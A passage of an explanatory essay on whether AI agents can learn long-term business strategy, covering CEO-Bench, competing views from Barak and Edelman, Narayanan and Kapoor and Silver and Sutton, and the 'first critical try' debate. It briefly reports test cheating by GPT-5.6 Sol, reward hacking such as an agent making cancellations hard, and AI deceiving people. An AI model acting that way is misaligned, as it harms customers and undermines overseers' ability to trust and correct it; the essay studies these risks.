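To separate the two skills, researchers could give the models the rule-based program's plan in writing and have them run the company for all 500 days. If the models finished near $15.8 million, their usual losses would come mainly from choosing badly, and more practice at long sequences of steps would help little. If they drifted from the plan, execution would be at least part of the problem. Some models might well drift, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it broke its own rule of taking one job at a time.

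## What the scarcity implies for advanced AI

Most current models run simulated companies badly, but models are improving quickly. Researchers disagree about whether the shortage of outcomes will prevent or only delay AI becoming much better than people at long-term strategy.

### Why AI's advantage might shrink with the horizon

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, divide work by how soon other people can judge it. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can assess a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI could plan years ahead. They then imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

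1. AI's main advantage over people is that it processes a lot of information quickly.
2. This helps a planner only as far ahead as anyone can predict the consequences of a decision.
3. Companies and countries become unpredictable beyond some horizon, where a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.
4. A human chief executive can use AI for the shorter-term work.
5. Therefore an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with AI help.

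Barak and Edelman compare this with weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead but not beyond that. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if information processing were the key to running a company, we would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%.

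In the same data, average scores also rise with company size, starting at 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at firms with 10 to 24 employees. Differences among people may also have little bearing on an agent that can read every customer's emails every week.

Unpredictability also matters less if the manager can revise the plan. Suppose an AI manager's decisions make its company grow half a percentage point faster each week than a rival's. After 72 weeks the company will be about 43% ahead, even though nobody could have predicted at the start what week 72 would be like. A human with a good AI adviser could achieve the same extra growth, so the AI's remaining advantage would come mostly from speed and from not needing a person to approve each decision.

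The 2026 simulations support Barak and Edelman's conclusion better than their reasoning. Every model in CEO-Bench earned less than a program that never changed its prices, so the models were poor strategists. But a fixed plan could make $15.8 million in the same economy, so unpredictability can't be the main reason they did poorly, even allowing for the tuning behind that plan.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares people and agents learning unfamiliar games over repeated attempts. The best participating college students reached higher maximum scores than any model. The top people did better when success required finding new strategies, while agents did better when it required long sequences of actions or precise calculation. Agents also repeated themselves more, with an average similarity between consecutive attempts of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the top three people, in games that stayed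 the same. These results fit Barak and Edelman's view of where AI is strong, but comparing models with the best students favours the humans.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long horizons weaken training. If an agent is rewarded only after H steps and any step may lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful reward falls exponentially with H. If companies each had a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake every week, 54% would survive 12 weeks, but only 2.5% would survive 72. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives.

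The decline is slower if the agent can recognise a dead end when it reaches one, as with the lock that stops at the first wrong switch. Their prediction has still held up fairly well. Reinforcement learning had little success outside games when they wrote. Developers now use it widely on language models, but mostly for work such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result within minutes.

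### Learning at the speed of the real world

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay mainly about how fast AI will change the economy, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve in a loop. A better car, for example, can drive in more realistic conditions, which provides better data for the next version. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving could increase from one round to the next.

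Their argument has these steps:

1. AI becomes reliable at consequential work by learning from real use.
2. Mistakes in real use are costly, so developers can expand it only gradually.
3. Much of what organisations know is unwritten or confidential, so each industry, and sometimes each organisation, must go through the process separately.
4. Therefore AI will transform such work over decades, even if the underlying models improve fast.

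How quickly outcomes accumulate for the 72-week company depends on how many more companies owners are willing to start in each round. Each round takes 72 weeks regardless of how many companies are running. Suppose one owner lets an agent run a single company and doubles the number after every round. Ten rounds would produce 1,023 outcomes in almost 14 years. If the owner multiplied the number by ten each time, four rounds would produce 1,111 outcomes in five and a half years. Owners could probably expand faster than car makers did, because a failed software company mostly costs people money, whereas a failed car can kill someone.

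The AI-run shop and café of 2026 are consistent with this account, since neither produced a final outcome in its first half-year. Both trials are too early to show whether the process will take five years or thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain from better models to effects on society. A high score in a simulated company would come near the start of that chain.

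They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate these forecasts can be and people have nearly reached that limit. If they are right, AI would have little advantage in any strategy that depends mainly on such forecasts.

### What agents learn from text and experience

An agent starting its first company already has knowledge from training. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year, so a model trained on a trillion tokens has taken in as much as a worker would in 500,000 years. (They write five million years, but their own figures give 500,000.) They use this to argue that experience after training may not change a model's basic abilities much.

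The comparison also suggests that a model has read about far more business plans than any founder has. But those accounts probably have the same survivorship bias as business backtests.

Practice on shorter tasks may fill some of the gaps, as the experiments with chained maths problems and simulated support work suggest. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 Claude Code agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island, where they sometimes set themselves goals and wrote the results into memory. The researchers then gave these agents and 13 otherwise identical newcomers an hour to reach assigned goals in a fresh copy of the world. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that agents can learn from their own notes, but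 weaker evidence that such learning transfers, because the experienced agents already knew the world they were tested in.

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) expect learning from experience to become the main source of progress. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that an agent trained only on human knowledge and judgement can't discover strategies that people underrate. They want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurements such as profit, exam results or a user's resting heart rate.

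Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as a recent success. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It takes about 140 million companies to produce a hundred million final cash figures in a year. But besides using final results, Silver and Sutton's agents would estimate the value of unfinished plans and learn to predict how the world responds to their actions.

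*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) takes a step in this direction by training agents without rewards on the situations that follow their own actions. The company's agent could learn this way which decisions lead to cancellations, but it would still need something like a value function to judge whether a price rise was worth it.

Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world takes time. A new drug needs real trials even if AI helped design it, and they suggest that such delays may be a "natural brake" on AI's ability to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree. The two pairs differ over how much an agent can learn before the final results arrive. The 2026 findings are discouraging, because agents in business simulations often ignored early evidence they already had, but they are not decisive, because better memory and training might correct this.

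### Pooling the experience of many companies

Copies of a model could also learn from each other. A human manager can pass on only part of what she knows, but a developer can train the next version of a model on records from every company the current version runs.

Suppose 9,000 owners each hand a software company to the same agent on the same day, and the developer has half of the copies raise the price in week 10. That sample is large enough to compare the two prices on final cash alone, but the developer won't have the result until week 72, when the model is long out of date.

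The companies also share some of their luck. If the results of any two companies have a correlation of ρ, n companies give as precise an estimate of the agent's average performance as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent companies would.

| Companies in the pool | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

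A recession could easily cause a correlation of 0.1, at which the last 9,900 companies add less evidence than one independent company would. A comparison between two prices is less affected, because the recession hits both groups. But the developer would learn only which price works better in a recession.

Pooling more varied companies reduces the shared luck but makes the lessons harder to apply. A price rise might add $50,000 at companies that sell to businesses and cost $50,000 at those that sell to consumers. With equal numbers of both in the pool, the average effect would be zero. The developer would have to analyse the two groups separately, and 9,000 companies split evenly among 90 kinds would provide only 100 of each.

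Some owners would also have to try the price that looks worse, and few are likely to volunteer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unwritten knowledge and privacy concerns to limit parallel learning, and no company wants what its agent learns to help a rival that uses the same model.

*Echo* (2026) describes another obstacle. Agents in use today gather vast amounts of experience, but they have no automatic way to tell whether an action achieved what the task required. Final cash doesn't have this problem because it appears in the accounts. Most of an agent's daily work, such as answering a customer, has no result that clear.

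Pooling should therefore help most with decisions that many similar companies make often and whose effects appear quickly. If results take four weeks to appear, a developer could run about 13 rounds of tests on renewal emails in a year. Pooling would help much less with one-time decisions, such as which market to enter.

### When there is no second attempt

An owner whose company goes bankrupt can start another. Some AI safety researchers worry about a failure from which nobody could recover. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, right on the "first critical try". Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties this phrase to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The argument can be set out like this:

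1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by observing failures and correcting them.
2. If AI systems with that much power had the wrong goals, they could cause a failure that left nobody able to correct it.
3. Weaker systems may not show how more powerful ones will behave.
4. Therefore developers may have to succeed the first time, without having seen the failure they need to prevent.

John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, adds that trial and error can break down even when people survive their mistakes. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal the harm it did to people. Detecting that harm would have required a large trial lasting decades, and the public's exposure to leaded petrol in effect served as that trial. Petrol companies had plenty of feedback about engines, but feedback about the most important outcome, people's health,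 came very late.

Several researchers reply that developers can still learn a great deal before the critical moment. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects such replies, including Paul Christiano's view that experiments and trial and error will provide a lot of feedback about what works. Another reply is that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer settings that are similar enough. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and fixing misaligned models instead of relying on getting alignment right the first time.

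These replies show that developers can learn something in advance, but they don't rule out that one failure could be final. Earlier failures help more the more closely they resemble the later one, and Carlsmith recognises that a core part of the worry is that AI may not offer similar enough practice. Developers would get a useful warning from a model that deceives people clumsily, but not from one that behaves well only because it can't yet succeed at anything else.

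### Short tests and long deployments

Even ordinary safety tests give weak assurance about long runs. If an agent passes 300 one-week tests without a serious incident, that result is still consistent with a risk of about 1% per week, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 72 weeks, that risk would mean a 52% chance of at least one serious incident.

This calculation assumes that week 50 is like week 1. An agent that eventually loses track of its own rules, as the shop manager Luna did, could pass a one-week test every time the developer ran it.

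OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. The behaviour appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long-running work. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests and improve its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It now recommends that tests match the length of real deployments.

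This supports the worry about short tests, and it also shows that smaller failures provided warning and practice. But it is OpenAI's own account and covers only the failures OpenAI noticed. The work it describes lasts hours, days or even weeks, so a test of the same length is still practical. For an agent that runs a company for 72 weeks, a full-length test would delay release by 72 weeks.

### What developers should reward

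Developers could also train agents on the results of long deployments, but this rewards whatever produced those results. Suppose the company's agent makes subscriptions hard to cancel. Cash in week 72 will be higher, so training will make the agent more likely to do this again, even if customers sue in week 80. Training on final cash can also reward the multi-step hacking that MONA is meant to prevent. The developer would discover either problem very late.

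Substitutes give faster feedback, but Goodhart's law applies to them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers still have the same problems. He argues that training models on human approval similarly hides the failures that people overlook. A commenter on his post objects that such training also fixes some problems, so it may do more good than harm if developers don't overuse it.

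The 2026 evidence for the risks of training on substitutes is stronger than the evidence for the risks of training on long-run outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat on METR's tasks show that recent models still exploit weaknesses in tests. Published examples of training on year-long real-world plans are hard to find, and the case against such training rests mostly on reasoning and small experiments.

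Silver and Sutton suggest letting users correct the reward as they go. If customers complained about cancellations, the owner could make complaints count against the agent. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. It also works only for harms that people notice in time. Drivers, for example, would have rated leaded petrol highly because they didn't notice the harm it caused.

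Barak and Edelman prefer short-term training objectives. Like MONA, this approach gives an agent no reason to do badly on one task to make a later one easier.

How much a company would lose by using only short-term AI depends on whether long-term training produces better strategists. It would lose little if Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of long-term planning. But if Silver and Sutton are right, the company would miss strategies that no human judge would have approved, and would have to compete with companies whose agents had found them.
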